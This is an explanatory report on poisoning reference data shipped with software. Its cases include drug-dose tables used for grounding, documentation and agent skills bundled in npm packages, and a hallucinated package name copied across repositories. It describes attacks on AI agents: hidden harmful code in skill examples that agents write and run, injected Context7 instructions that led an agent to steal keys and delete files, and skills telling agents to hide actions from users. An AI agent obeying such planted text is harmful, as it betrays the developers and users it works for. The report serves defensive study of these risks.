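# Poisoned reference data shipped with software and its effect on language-model answers

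## How a bundled reference dataset reaches a model's answers

A bundled reference dataset is a fixed collection of facts or documentation that a language model uses to answer questions. Developers store it with a program's code or deliver it inside a software package. It typically contains drug doses, tax thresholds, error codes or the manual of a programming library. The dataset is a file separate from the model, so anyone who changes a figure in it changes what the application tells users about that figure, without changing the model or the code.

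Grounding means giving a model reference text along with a question so that it bases its answer on that text. If the dataset is small, the program can put all of it into the prompt, the text that the model receives. For larger datasets, developers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step picks the passages most similar to the question and adds only those to the prompt. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a knowledge store, a retriever and a generator. The retriever turns the question and each stored passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. In the notation of *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending such systems, a document d gets the score s(q, d) = sim(f_Q(q), f_D(d)) for a question q, where f_Q and f_D compute the embeddings and sim measures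 how close they are. The passages with the highest scores go into the prompt whether or not they are true, and the generator, which is the language model, writes an answer from them.

Developers do this because models often do not know the current rule. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) asked 28 models 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, once with the question alone and once with the governing clause added. Without the clause, the models' accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 92.7%. Of the 791 cases in which a model answered wrongly in at least one condition, 684 (86%) were wrong without the clause and right with it. Epstein had written the answers from these same clauses, so the figures show how well grounding works under ideal conditions. They also show how heavily an answer can depend on the supplied text, though Epstein did not test the effect of supplying an outdated clause.

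### The path of one record

Suppose that a pharmacy assistant ships with a table in which one row gives the maximum daily dose of a medicine as 40 mg. The figure comes from a source such as a regulator's label or a commercial drug database. The publisher's editors can change it, and often nobody else checks whether it is right. Some drug data is then distributed on a schedule. Enterprise Health's *Drug Interaction/Allergy Warnings*, a help page for medical-record software, describes a weekly import of update files from First Databank, a supplier of drug data. The import runs on Saturdays at 2 a.m. and finishes by completely reloading the databases. A nightly job on each client's server then looks for the changes.

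In the invented case, a developer copies the row by hand into the project's repository, the shared store of its files and their history. The copy enters as a commit (a recorded change), which anyone with write access can make. Everyone else has to send a pull request, which asks a maintainer (a person with the right to approve changes or publish releases) to accept the commit. Automatic tests usually run at this point. They check that the table has the right columns and the dose column holds numbers, so a dose of either 40 or 400 would pass.

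A maintainer is then supposed to review the change. Reviewers can often tell whether code will work by reading it, but to check a dose they have to look it up in the source it came from. Large data files are also hard to review because code-hosting sites may not show every change. According to GitHub's *Repository limits*, the site automatically loads 400 lines and 20 KB of the changes to a single file, allows at most 20,000 lines or 500 KB, and does not show the rest. Atlassian's *Limits for viewing content and diffs* gives a lower limit for Bitbucket of 2,000 changed lines or 100 KB per file. An update to a national drug table could exceed either limit, and one altered row could be in the part that the browser doesn't display. A reviewer can download both versions and compare them, but has to think of doing so.

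To publish a release, a maintainer or an automated build service bundles the code and data into a package and uploads it to a registry, a public store from which other developers download it. Anyone who controls the build service or holds the publishing credentials can change the row at this stage, so that the package contains a figure that appears in no commit. The registry normally checks the credentials but does not check the doses.

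The pharmacy's developers list the package as a dependency, meaning outside code that their program installs and relies on. They choose which versions to accept, and the installer can compare the download with a fingerprint on record. After installation, any administrator of the server can edit the file on disk, and few programs check its fingerprint again. An indexing job then cuts the table into passages and stores their embeddings, often in a separate database with its own write permissions. Operators normally check that the job finished. If a developer later corrects the file, searches keep returning the old passage until somebody rebuilds the index.

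When a user asks about the medicine, the retriever selects the row and the program inserts it into the prompt using a template that the application's developers can change. A filter may check the prompt for hidden instructions, but a plain dose is not an instruction. The model then writes the answer and may well use the number unchanged. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) describes a case in which a retrieved passage gave 25 ng/mL as the upper limit of a laboratory value. The limit did not apply to the question, but the model used it and classified a reading of 28 ng/mL as abnormal. Output filters mainly check for abuse and forbidden topics. If the application cites its source, a user who follows the citation finds the same wrong row.

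Researchers have studied attacks on the early part of this path much more than defences of it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 works by the point at which each attack or defence first acts. That point is the knowledge base, before any search takes place, in 42 of the 64 papers mainly about attacks and in four of the 56 mainly about defences.

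### Who makes the bad edit

A wrong figure can enter at any of these points, and which defenses work depends on who adds it. An outsider first needs write access, perhaps through a stolen password or a pull request that a hurried maintainer accepts. Strong logins and signature checks work against outsiders who lack the credentials or signing keys that legitimate contributors have. An insider, such as an employee or a maintainer, already has permission to change the data and may hold a valid signing key. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) grades attackers similarly, from those who add documents with no proof of origin, to those who forge the proof, to compromised employees whose signatures are genuine.

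An application accepts its supplier's updates by design, so bad data from a break-in or a fault at the supplier can arrive the same way. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes such a fault at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, in software that involved no language model. The hospital's reminder program relied on a separate service to sort drugs into classes. After a server restart, that service stopped classifying any drug, including aspirin, as an antiplatelet. Although nobody had edited the reminder rule, for 19 days the program urged doctors to start antiplatelet treatment for heart patients, including those already taking it, and produced an estimated 69,592 extra reminders.

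Controls that let through a trusted colleague's corrections also let through that colleague's errors, whether accidental or deliberate. Epstein made an accidental error in the benchmark's own reference data. One question was about how long an Aboriginal teenager should receive preventive treatment after one episode of acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. Epstein took the answer, ten years or until age 21, from a 2017 review, but the 2020 edition of the Australian guideline had changed the minimum to five years or until age 21, whichever is longer. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current rule and were marked wrong, while eight gave the old rule and scored a point. A later release of the benchmark corrected the answer.

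### Added entries, in-place edits and poisoned training data

An added entry is a new false record that competes with the true ones. It must outrank them in the search to have any effect, and even then the model may also receive the true record and detect the conflict. An in-place edit alters an existing record and leaves no true copy beside it. The altered row keeps its heading, its source label and nearly the same place in the search results. When Patil changed single numbers in existing passages, such as a year from 1788 to 1789, the average similarity between the old and new embeddings was 0.9964, where 1 means no difference. A table of doses usually has one row per fact, so in-place edits are the more plausible threat to bundled data, although much of the experimental work concerns added documents.

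Both kinds of edit differ from poisoning a model's training data. *ToxicRAG* (2026) bases the distinction on whether an attack changes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Conventional data poisoning changes them, whereas poisoning a knowledge base changes only the text that the model reads when it answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise lists control of training data and control of the resources that a model reads at run time as separate attacker capabilities.

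In practice, poisoned training data and a poisoned bundled dataset differ in how developers repair them. Restoring a clean training file does not fix a model that has already learned from the bad one, so its developer has to retrain it or go back to an earlier version. To repair a bundled dataset, the developer restores the row, publishes a new release and rebuilds the index. Every installation still has to take the update, which does not correct answers the model has already given.

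### How far one edit reaches

A simple product gives the scale of the damage:

wrong answers per day = questions per day × share that use the record × probability that the model repeats it

For example, if an application receives 200,000 questions a day, 0.1% of them draw on the altered row, and the model repeats that row nine times in ten, the application gives 200,000 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 180 wrong answers a day, or 5,400 in 30 days. If several applications install the same package, their wrong answers add together. There may be fewer injuries than wrong answers, since a pharmacist may spot an absurd dose and one user may ask several times.

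The 0.9 is an assumption, and the actual rate varies widely between models. *HealthContradict* (2025) measured how often two small models abandoned a correct answer after reading misleading biomedical text. Meditron3-8B, a medical model, did so in 31.9% of cases, and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, the general model it is based on, did so in 58.7%. Replacing the 0.9 with these rates gives about 64 or 117 wrong answers a day in the illustration. Both rates cover questions the model could answer correctly without help. The rate is probably higher when the model never learned the fact, which is the usual reason for supplying a table, because it then has no answer of its own to compare with the false one.

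A wrong number in a bundled dataset can go unnoticed for a long time. Error logs record events such as a missing file, a failed connection or a malformed table. A well-formed row with the wrong number in it causes none of these, so the search succeeds, the model responds, and the log shows no error.

Wright and colleagues describe a silent fault that lasted 850 days. In 2009 somebody at the Boston hospital added two clauses, apparently by accident, to the rule that reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead. The clauses made the rule always false, so an estimated 176,708 reminders never appeared. The staff's manual change log had no entry for the edit, and no test checked that rules outside a planned change still worked. A software fault had corrupted the automatic audit log, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. They found the problem only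 because another reminder, about a heart drug whose internal code had changed in November 2009, failed during a demonstration in February 2013. That failure led them to plot the daily volume of all 201 active alerts. By contrast, users complained almost at once when false reminders surged.

The comparison with bundled data is imperfect. A wrong dose is easier to notice than a missing reminder because it appears on a screen, where somebody may recognize the error, while a doctor who gets no reminder has nothing to question. But the plot that exposed the problem with the lead rule would not reveal wrong doses, because the application produces as many answers as before. At 180 a day, wrong answers would total 153,000 over 850 days.

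### Approved, by whom, and true

Software developers have good tools for detecting changes to a file. A hash is a short value computed from the file, and it changes if any byte changes. A digital signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key approved those exact bytes.

A lockfile, kept in the repository, lists the exact version of every dependency, usually with a hash for each. According to *package-lock.json*, a documentation page from npm, the main JavaScript registry, the file's purpose is to make later installations identical to the recorded one. Without a lockfile, an installer may take any release within an allowed range. *The package-lock.json guide* gives the example of a project that accepts version 5.6.0 of a package and might receive 5.7.0 or 5.8.1 some months later, along with whatever data those releases contain.

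A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where and how a file was produced, and from what source. SLSA, a specification for protecting the software supply chain, recommends a standard format for these statements.

These tools bear on three questions, which are easy to run together:

1. Are these the approved bytes?
2. Who approved them?
3. Are they true?

A hash or lockfile shows whether the bytes are the approved ones, if someone recorded the hash before the bad edit. If the edit came earlier, the lockfile will deliver the same wrong dose to every installation. A signature helps show who approved the bytes, but it only identifies a key, which may have been stolen. An attestation adds a record of how the package was built from source, so it can expose a row inserted during the build, but none of these tools can show whether 40 mg is the right dose.

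To find out whether a row is correct, somebody has to compare it with a source outside the file or run a known-answer test, an automatic check that the system still gives the established answer to a fixed question. The test is unreliable if the expected answer is wrong, as it was in Epstein's rheumatic fever question, which was in effect a known-answer test. To guard against stale data, the benchmark stores a verbatim quotation from each question's source, and a program fetches the source again to confirm that the quotation is still there. This check can't detect outdated advice, because a review published in 2017 will still contain the quoted sentence even if a later guideline contradicts it.

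## Documentation shipped inside npm packages for coding agents

Software libraries change faster than the models that write code with them. A coding agent, a program in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code, may therefore call a function by an old name that the model learned in training. Some publishers now address this by including documentation for the agent in the package, so the agent can read text that matches the version on the developer's machine. This documentation is a reference dataset installed with the dependency.

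### The manual inside Next.js

The clearest current example is Next.js, Vercel's framework for building websites. Version 16.2, announced on March 18, includes the full documentation in the npm package as Markdown, a plain-text format (Next.js, 2026). The files are in `node_modules/next/dist/docs`, inside the folder that holds a project's installed dependencies. They match the documentation website except for its pages on individual error messages, and an agent can open them offline. Upgrading Next.js replaces the documentation along with the code.

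An agent may not look in that folder, so Next.js also points to it in AGENTS.md, a text file at the top of a project that agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot read when they start a session. The program that sets up a new Next.js project creates this file with an instruction to read the relevant page before writing any code. The March version added: "Your training data is outdated — the docs are the source of truth." The current guide, updated on October 13, 2026, has a milder warning that functions and file layouts may differ from what the model learned.

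Since version 16.3, the development server, which runs a site on the developer's own machine, has managed this instruction. According to Next.js, the server adds the block when it detects a coding agent, restores it if somebody deletes it, and leaves the rest of AGENTS.md alone. Developers can turn this off with one setting, but by default a routine upgrade is enough to direct agents working on an existing project to the bundled folder.

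A bad edit to this documentation would spread much as the wrong dose did in the pharmacy example, and signatures and hashes would not expose it once a maintainer had approved it. Teams that upgrade would also be unlikely to notice it. They normally leave `node_modules` out of their repositories, so a reviewer sees a new version number and hash in the lockfile but not the altered page. AGENTS.md is in the repository, but it contains only the unchanged pointer to the documentation.

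### Skills that arrive with a dependency

TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries, offers a tool called Intent that lets any library do something similar. Gerrard and Mathews (2026) presented it on March 4 in *Introducing TanStack Intent*. With Intent, maintainers write agent skills and publish them inside their npm packages. An agent skill is a folder of instructions and reference files, centred on a file named SKILL.md, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. One TanStack skill, for instance, explains how to handle the search parameters in a web address and lists common mistakes.

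Other publishers followed quickly. Two days after the launch, the database company Electric announced in *Agent skills now shipping in our npm packages* (2026) that its packages included skills. Payload's *AI Tooling* describes a skill that ships inside the content management system's npm package and likewise always matches the installed version.

TanStack's *Overview* sets out how a skill reaches an agent:

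1. The developer runs Intent, which searches the project's installed dependencies for skills.
2. Intent adds a short block of guidance to AGENTS.md or a similar file, so that the agent knows how to find them.
3. When a task calls for a skill, the agent runs a command that returns the SKILL.md text for the installed version of the package.

The search covers dependencies of dependencies, so it can find skills from packages that the developer never chose directly. Intent reads the skills as files without running the packages' code, so a malicious package can't use the search to run a program. The agent may still follow whatever a malicious skill recommends.

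When a package updates, its skills update too. Gerrard and Mathews present this as an advantage, because a maintainer can correct a skill for everybody in the next release. A mistake or malicious edit reaches the same people in the same way.

The main control is an allowlist, a list in the project's settings of the packages whose skills may reach the agent. TanStack's *Configuration* explains that an entry can name a package, a group of packages or a single skill. Allowing a package does not allow its dependencies, which need their own entries. If a project has no list, Intent makes every skill it finds available and prints a notice that this behavior will end. A future version will require a list.

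The allowlist controls who may supply text but does not record which text the developer approved. An entry for a package also admits any skills its maintainers add later. An entry for a single skill keeps the others out, but that skill's content can still change. TanStack's *Trust model* states that Intent does not yet track such changes or notify developers about them. The lockfile delays any change until somebody accepts a new version, but a developer who wants to know whether the instructions changed must then compare the files by hand. Intent rejects skills taken directly from git repositories until it can record an exact revision and content hash, so its developers evidently see a need for pinning where there is no npm release.

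pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, now has a similar feature with different defaults. According to pnpm's *Agent Skills*, the installer looks for skills only in a project's direct dependencies and gives the agent none of them until a developer approves the package. That approval then covers every skill in every later version. pnpm is therefore stricter than Intent on first use, but after approval a changed skill gets through just as easily.

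Intent has stronger checks for maintainers. Each skill can list the documentation pages its author based it on, and a command flags the skill for review when those pages change. Another command uses stored content fingerprints to find skills that need a new review. These checks help a careful team find outdated advice before a release. They offer little protection if an attacker can edit both the skills and the stored fingerprints, or publish a package without the team's review. TanStack's maintainers have reason to worry about this, since attackers compromised TanStack in May 2026.

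In April 2026 TanStack's *Agent Skills Registry*, a public index of these packages, listed 111 packages with 383 skills. By August it listed 523 packages, 1,676 skills and 11,339 indexed versions. An October copy of the page has the same totals, which may mean that the counter had stopped updating. TanStack's *Get Listed on the Registry* explains that a program finds packages by a keyword and indexes each new version automatically, with no manual submission. A listing therefore doesn't show that anyone has checked the text. The totals leave out packages that ship skills or documentation without the keyword.

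Some of the listed packages are widely used. Redux Toolkit, which has eight skills, had 140.9 million downloads a month. Far fewer agents than that will have read its skills, since automated builds download packages repeatedly and many developers don't use Intent. TanStack still labels Intent an alpha release and reports about 180,000 downloads of it a week. TanStack could not easily count the agents that a bad skill affected, because Intent can confirm that it returned a skill's text but not that the model followed it.

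### Vercel's test of bundled documentation

Before Next.js put its documentation in the package, Vercel tested how best to get an agent to use that documentation. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes programming tasks that required functions new in Next.js 16 and missing from the models' training data. Automatic checks tested whether the agent's code built, passed a linter (a program that looks for common errors) and behaved correctly. Vercel ran the same tasks in four configurations and allowed retries to reduce the effect of random variation.

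| What the agent had | Tasks passed | Build | Linter | Behavior tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% | 84% | 95% | 63% |
| A documentation skill it could choose to load | 53% | 84% | 89% | 58% |
| The skill, plus instructions to use it | 79% | 95% | 100% | 84% |
| A documentation index always in view | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The optional skill made no difference to the overall result, largely because the agent never loaded it in 56% of cases. When Vercel added an instruction to AGENTS.md to use the skill, the agent did so in more than 95% of cases and passed 79% of the tasks.

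The wording of that instruction also affected the results. When Vercel told the agent that it must load the skill, the agent read the documentation first and tended to miss details of the project. It did better when told to explore the project first. In one task, the agent wrote a correct page under both wordings but made a change to the configuration file only when told to explore first.

For the fourth configuration, Vercel put an index of the documentation, about 8 KB of text, into AGENTS.md. The index listed the available files, and the agent opened the ones it needed. Vercel also instructed the agent to prefer what it retrieved to what it had learned in training. With the index always in context, the agent no longer had to decide whether to look for documentation, and it passed every task.

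Vercel develops Next.js, so it had an interest in the outcome, and it also wrote the tasks and ran the test. It revised the tasks along the way, removing ambiguous prompts and adding more functions that the models had not learned. These changes are sensible but favor documentation, so the gain would probably be smaller in everyday work with familiar functions. The test may also have been small, since every percentage in the table fits a set of 19 tasks, with 10, 10, 15 and 19 passes. If there were 19 tasks, the third and fourth configurations differed by four passes. Next.js now ships a short pointer to a folder instead of the index that Vercel tested, so the 100% result does not strictly apply to the current product.

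Even so, a rise from 53% to 100% means that the documentation decided the outcome of nearly half the tasks. On those tasks, the agent did not know enough to succeed without the supplied pages, so it would have had little basis for rejecting a page that was wrong. Documentation that can improve results this much can presumably also make them worse, but Vercel did not measure that. All the documentation in its test was meant to be correct, as were the clinical clauses in Epstein's benchmark.

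The harm a wrong page could do depends on the kind of error. A misspelled function name usually breaks the build, so the agent sees the error message and tries something else. If an example omits the check on a user's permissions, the code still builds and passes any test that doesn't cover permissions. A wrong package name can also spread unnoticed for a while, as the invented name react-codeshift did across 237 repositories.

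### Harmful code hidden in examples

In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (April 2026), Qu, Deng and colleagues tested whether agents would copy harmful code from a skill's documentation. Using a test framework they called PoisonedSkills, they placed harmful steps inside code examples and configuration templates, with no instructions to do anything harmful. They theorized that agents trust such examples as patterns for their own code and then run what they have written.

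The researchers wrote 81 malicious skills by hand and used Claude Opus 4.6 to expand them into a set of 1,070, covering 15 types of attack. They loaded each skill into an agent and gave it a routine request to process a file, testing eight combinations of four agent programs and five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then classified each run by whether the agent refused, wrote the harmful code or ran it. Two security experts independently checked a random tenth of these judgments and largely agreed with them. The researchers also repeated every apparently successful attack at least three times and counted it only if most repeats gave the same result.

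| Agent program and model | Wrote or ran the harmful code | Ran it | Technical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
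| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The paper's headline range of 11.6% to 33.5% includes runs in which the agent wrote the harmful code but did not run it. The agent ran the code in 2.3% to 27.1% of cases. Two of the agent-model combinations look safer than they were because the percentages include crashed runs as failed attacks. Codex has the lowest headline figure, 11.6%, but only 417 of its 1,070 runs finished. It wrote or ran the harmful code in 124 of those, or about 30%. OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 finished 380 runs and ran the harmful code in 273 of them, or 72%.

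Hiding harmful code in an example worked better than asking for it openly. With Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6, explicit instructions never succeeded in 1,070 attempts, while the hidden versions succeeded 25 times. The successful attacks tended to look like ordinary setup work. Only one sample got all three models to run it under Claude Code. It was a nine-line change to a settings file that added an outside package source. In a separate demonstration, Codex created similar settings files without violating its write restrictions. Such files remain after the session ends and affect later installations.

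The agent program also made a large difference to how often some models ran the harmful code. GLM-4.7 ran it in 2.4% of cases under Claude Code, which has its own permission checks, and in 27.1% under OpenHands, which relied on the model to refuse. The two programs differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those checks. All five models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

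The study also assumed that the agent had already loaded the malicious skill. In practice, the agent might not load it, as Vercel found with its optional documentation skill. The pointer in Next.js's AGENTS.md is meant to avoid this problem, so bundled documentation would probably reach the model more reliably than a skill that the agent has to choose.

Qu and colleagues tested harmful code, not false facts, but in both cases an agent copies an example because it appears in the documentation, and Next.js's documentation has many examples. Under Claude Code, the models refused between 78% and 86% of the malicious skills, often because the text contained recognizable signs of an attack. An outdated setting or a wrong default value has no such signs, so factual errors might get through more often.

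The defenses in the study have the same limit. An automatic scanner caught 90.7% of the malicious skills. Of the 99 it missed, 27 also got past the models' own safeguards. After the researchers' report, the developers of OpenHands added a warning that repository content is untrusted, and the agent then refused all three attacks that had previously worked. Three cases are too few for a reliable rate. The warning also conflicts with the purpose of bundled documentation, which is useful only if the agent relies on it. A model can be cautious about a suspicious command, but a general warning will not help it decide which of two plausible function names is correct.

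### Malicious skills in public registries

Attackers had published malicious skills before Qu and colleagues ran their experiment. In *Do Not Mention This to the User* (February 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues examined 98,380 skills from two community registries, which index skills from public GitHub repositories. A search for suspicious patterns, done partly by a language model, narrowed these to 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran the candidates in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what each one did. Two researchers then manually reviewed the 762 cases of suspicious behavior and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. One was presented as a calculator but gave an outsider control of the user's machine.

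The researchers counted each use of an attack technique as one vulnerability and found 632 in the 157 skills. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md files, 8.5% were in program files, and the rest were in configuration files and other sources. A security check that covers only code would therefore miss most of them.

The 84.2% includes more than attempts to manipulate the agent through instructions, such as telling it to ignore safety rules or hide something from the user. Only 209 of the 632 vulnerabilities were of that kind. Even if all 209 were in SKILL.md files, at least 323 of the vulnerabilities in those files were something else, such as a command to download and run a program. A single actor also published 54.1% of the malicious skills, using templates that imitated well-known brands, so the figure partly reflects one attacker's habits. None of the vulnerabilities was false reference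 data of the kind in the pharmacy example, but they show that documentation is a practical place to put an attack on an agent, and that reviewers of a package update should read the Markdown files as well as the code.

The true number of malicious skills was probably higher. The researchers reviewed a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and found that about 2% were attacks that needed several sessions to take effect. Most of the others contained triggers that had not fired within each test's 60-second limit.

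Signatures would have done little to stop these publishers, because they wrote the malicious text and could have signed it with their own keys. Checking publishers' identities might have exposed the imitations of known brands. The researchers found the attacks by running the skills and watching the results, and the registries removed all 157 malicious skills after the researchers reported them. Removal doesn't delete the copies that people have already installed.

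Liu and colleagues did not examine skills inside npm packages, so the 0.16% figure is not an estimate for TanStack's registry. Developers usually choose a package for its code, which gives its publisher some reputation to protect. The community registries are more like skills.sh, Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, from which a developer can install a skill by naming the owner and repository.

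### The Context7 flaw

Context7, a service run by Upstash, delivers documentation over the network instead of inside a package. It uses an MCP server, a program that connects agents to outside tools and data through a common protocol. When a developer asks an agent about a library, the agent requests the current documentation from Context7. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports more than 8 million npm downloads of the server.

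Library owners could add their own instructions for agents, and Context7 passed these on unchanged. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library. Researchers at the security company Noma showed that an attacker could add harmful instructions and then wait for developers to ask about that library. In their test, the agent looked for files containing passwords and keys, sent the contents to an outside repository and deleted files from the developer's machine. The harmful instructions came through the same trusted channel as the real documentation, so the agent had no reliable way to tell them apart.

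Noma reported the flaw on February 18, 2026. Upstash began work on it the next day and on February 23 deployed a fix that filtered the owners' instructions and added other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence that anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

Six months later, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities added an entry that almost certainly describes the flaw from February, though it made the problem look new. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), published on August 18, lists Context7 "through 2.1.2" as vulnerable and names no fixed version. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* credits the discovery to a researcher at Noma and describes the same feature, with the same theft and deletion of files. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026) shows that VulnCheck reserved the catalogue number only on August 17. Snyk's *@upstash/context7-mcp*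 dates version 2.1.4 to March 10, so the affected versions were already old by then.

The entry may name no fixed version because of how the service is built. Context7 publishes its MCP server's code but keeps the system that supplies the documentation private. Upstash could have filtered the instructions there without changing the package. If so, users still running version 2.1.2 in August were already protected, even though a scanner that compares version numbers would have flagged it.

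A central service can correct bad text for all its users at once, as Upstash apparently did in five days. The maintainers of Next.js can't do this with the documentation in their package, because a wrong page stays in every project until somebody upgrades the package there. But bundled text stays the same between questions. If an agent writes bad code, an investigator can find the package version in the lockfile, download it, and read the same page. The user of a network service normally has no such copy, and the text may have changed by the time anybody looks.

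## An invented package name copied into 237 repositories

A language model apparently invented the package name react-codeshift while writing agent skills. A developer published the skills on GitHub, and other people copied them for three months. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido, which sells security products, describes finding the name in 237 public repositories and registering it before an attacker could. No attacker had planted the name, and Eriksen reports no harm to anyone.

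### How the name spread

The error began with a commit on October 17, 2025, which added 47 model-written skills to the public repository wshobson/agents. At least two of them, react-modernization and dependency-upgrade, contained commands that began with `npx react-codeshift`. The npx tool, which comes with npm, runs a program from a package and offers to download the package first if it isn't on the machine.

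The name blends two real packages, jscodeshift (Facebook's tool for rewriting JavaScript code automatically) and react-codemod (the React team's collection of ready-made rewrites). The rest of the skill's command was plausible too, because it called a script named rename-unsafe-lifecycles, and npm's *react-codemod* page lists a rewrite with that name. Such blends made up 38% of the invented names in a 2025 test of 16 models, according to Durnas in *What is Slopsquatting*, a second article from Aikido.

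About 100 of the repositories were forks (copies of the whole original repository) that kept the skill at its original path. One user copied it into more than 30 repositories. A few people moved it to other folders, and one translated it into Japanese. Another changed npx to bunx, a package runner that downloads from the same registry. Eriksen traces all 237 repositories to the October commit but breaks down only about 140 of them.

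Eriksen calls the spread shallow because no popular project had copied the skill, though the original repository was itself popular. The open-source index ecosyste.ms recorded 17,647 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 1,953 forks for it four days before the commit. Those forks received the error only if their owners later pulled in the update.

The figure of 237 also omits private repositories and copies on developers' own machines. Claude Marketplaces' *React Modernization* listing, last updated in August 2026, shows 12,700 installs of the skill. Unrelated skills from the same repository have almost identical totals, so many people probably installed the whole collection without needing this skill. The listing doesn't show how many people installed the skill while it still contained the error.

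### What the download counts show

Eriksen had been looking for such names since July 2025. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recounts following the instructions for a database library and getting an error because the package named in the instructions had never been published. Eriksen then wrote scripts to collect npx commands from the documentation of npm packages and check each name against the registry. In December, Eriksen extended the search to GitHub, where react-codeshift kept appearing. Eriksen registered that name with an empty package on January 14, 2026.

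npm recorded about 74 downloads on the first day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. Eriksen attributes the first-day burst to registry mirrors and security scanners, which download every new release. An unused package normally drops to zero after that, so Eriksen takes the later downloads as proof that agents were following the skills.

The counts do not prove this. The 12 later downloads bring the total to about 86, and in *npx Confusion* Eriksen treats totals below about 100 as probably all noise. One package there had 83 downloads and three others had between 91 and 99, apparently over about six months. At react-codeshift's later rate of 2.4 downloads a day, each would have gained more than 400 in that time, so traffic to those four must have almost stopped after the first burst. This supports Eriksen's claim that background downloads soon die out, but it doesn't show that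 they stop within a day. A few slow scanners could account for 12 downloads in five days. A count over several months would have been a much better test.

An earlier invented package name was used more heavily. In 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security registered huggingface-cli, a Python package name that models kept inventing. Durnas reports more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the false install command into the documentation of one of its repositories.

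Even when a download came from a genuine attempt to use react-codeshift, the count doesn't show who or what made the attempt. An agent, a person pasting the command, an automated build and a curious researcher would each add one download. The counts also don't show how many machines were involved, or whether anyone had tried the command before January 14, when the package was not yet on npm. Some agents may well have run the command, given how many people had the skill, but the evidence doesn't confirm this or show how many did.

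Aikido has a commercial interest in the more alarming reading. Durnas repeats the claim that agents made the later downloads without adding new evidence, and recommends Aikido's own tool for checking packages. The account of the copying is more reliable because other people could check the public commit and copies.

### Why the error lasted

Until Eriksen registered the name, anyone who ran the command got a package-not-found error. Either few people ran it in those three months, or those who did failed to get it corrected. Eriksen saw no sign that a person had reviewed the 47 skills. Eriksen argues that people check such files less carefully than code because they read them as documentation. The owner may have read them and missed the mistake, since the name looks right to anyone who doesn't look it up.

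Because the package did not exist, this error was easier to notice than a wrong dose in a table, but it also made an attack possible. Anyone could register the name, and the same command would then download that person's code. The attacker could do this without access to any of the 237 repositories or any change to their files. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. npm rejects some new names that are too similar to existing ones, but it accepted react-codeshift.

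The original skill had been corrected by February 16, 2026, when Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), a security audit, described a version that runs jscodeshift instead. That version had a different weakness, because each time it downloaded rewrite scripts from GitHub and ran whatever they then contained. By August the commands were no longer in the skill's main file.

The correction did not automatically reach the copies. The *react-modernization* page on skills.sh shows a copy from another repository that still has the invented command, just below a line that installs the real jscodeshift. The owner of a fork can pull in changes from the original, but somebody who copied only the file may have no record of where it came from. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, examined 1.43 million public skills and found a version number in only 20% of them. Names are little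 help in finding the original, because 59% of the skills had the same name as at least one other, nearly always one with different contents.

*Skill Constellations* (2026) tracked copied skills on GitHub and found that only 20.9% took up a later edit of their source. If the same share applied here, about 190 of the 236 copies would keep the invented name. The paper cites earlier research in which 47% to 84% of copied code files received security fixes from the original. The gap may be partly because people have more reason to adopt a security fix than an ordinary edit. The odds that all identical copies of a skill changed in the same way were 3.3 times as high when one person owned them all.

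### Which checks would have worked

The simplest check is to look up every package named in a skill before publishing the skill. In October 2025, a short script that queried npm would have flagged react-codeshift. The script has to read the Markdown text, because skills rarely list their dependencies anywhere else. Jia and colleagues found that 15.5% of skills depend directly on packages, while only 1.4% have a field for declaring dependencies of any kind. In their test of 500 skills, five standard tools for listing software components found between 39% and 66% of the package dependencies.

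Scanning only installation scripts would also miss most of the relevant text. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 48,682 skills for unintentional security flaws and found that risky install commands were 6.6 to 22.8 times as common in SKILL.md files as in installation scripts. These were mostly commands such as downloading a script and running it immediately, not invented names, but a wrong package name is likely to appear in the same files.

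Looking up a package in the registry is more reliable than asking a model whether it exists. In *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), a model scored 51% at telling real skill names from invented ones, where guessing would give 50%. Package names may be easier to judge, but a lookup is quick and gives a definite answer.

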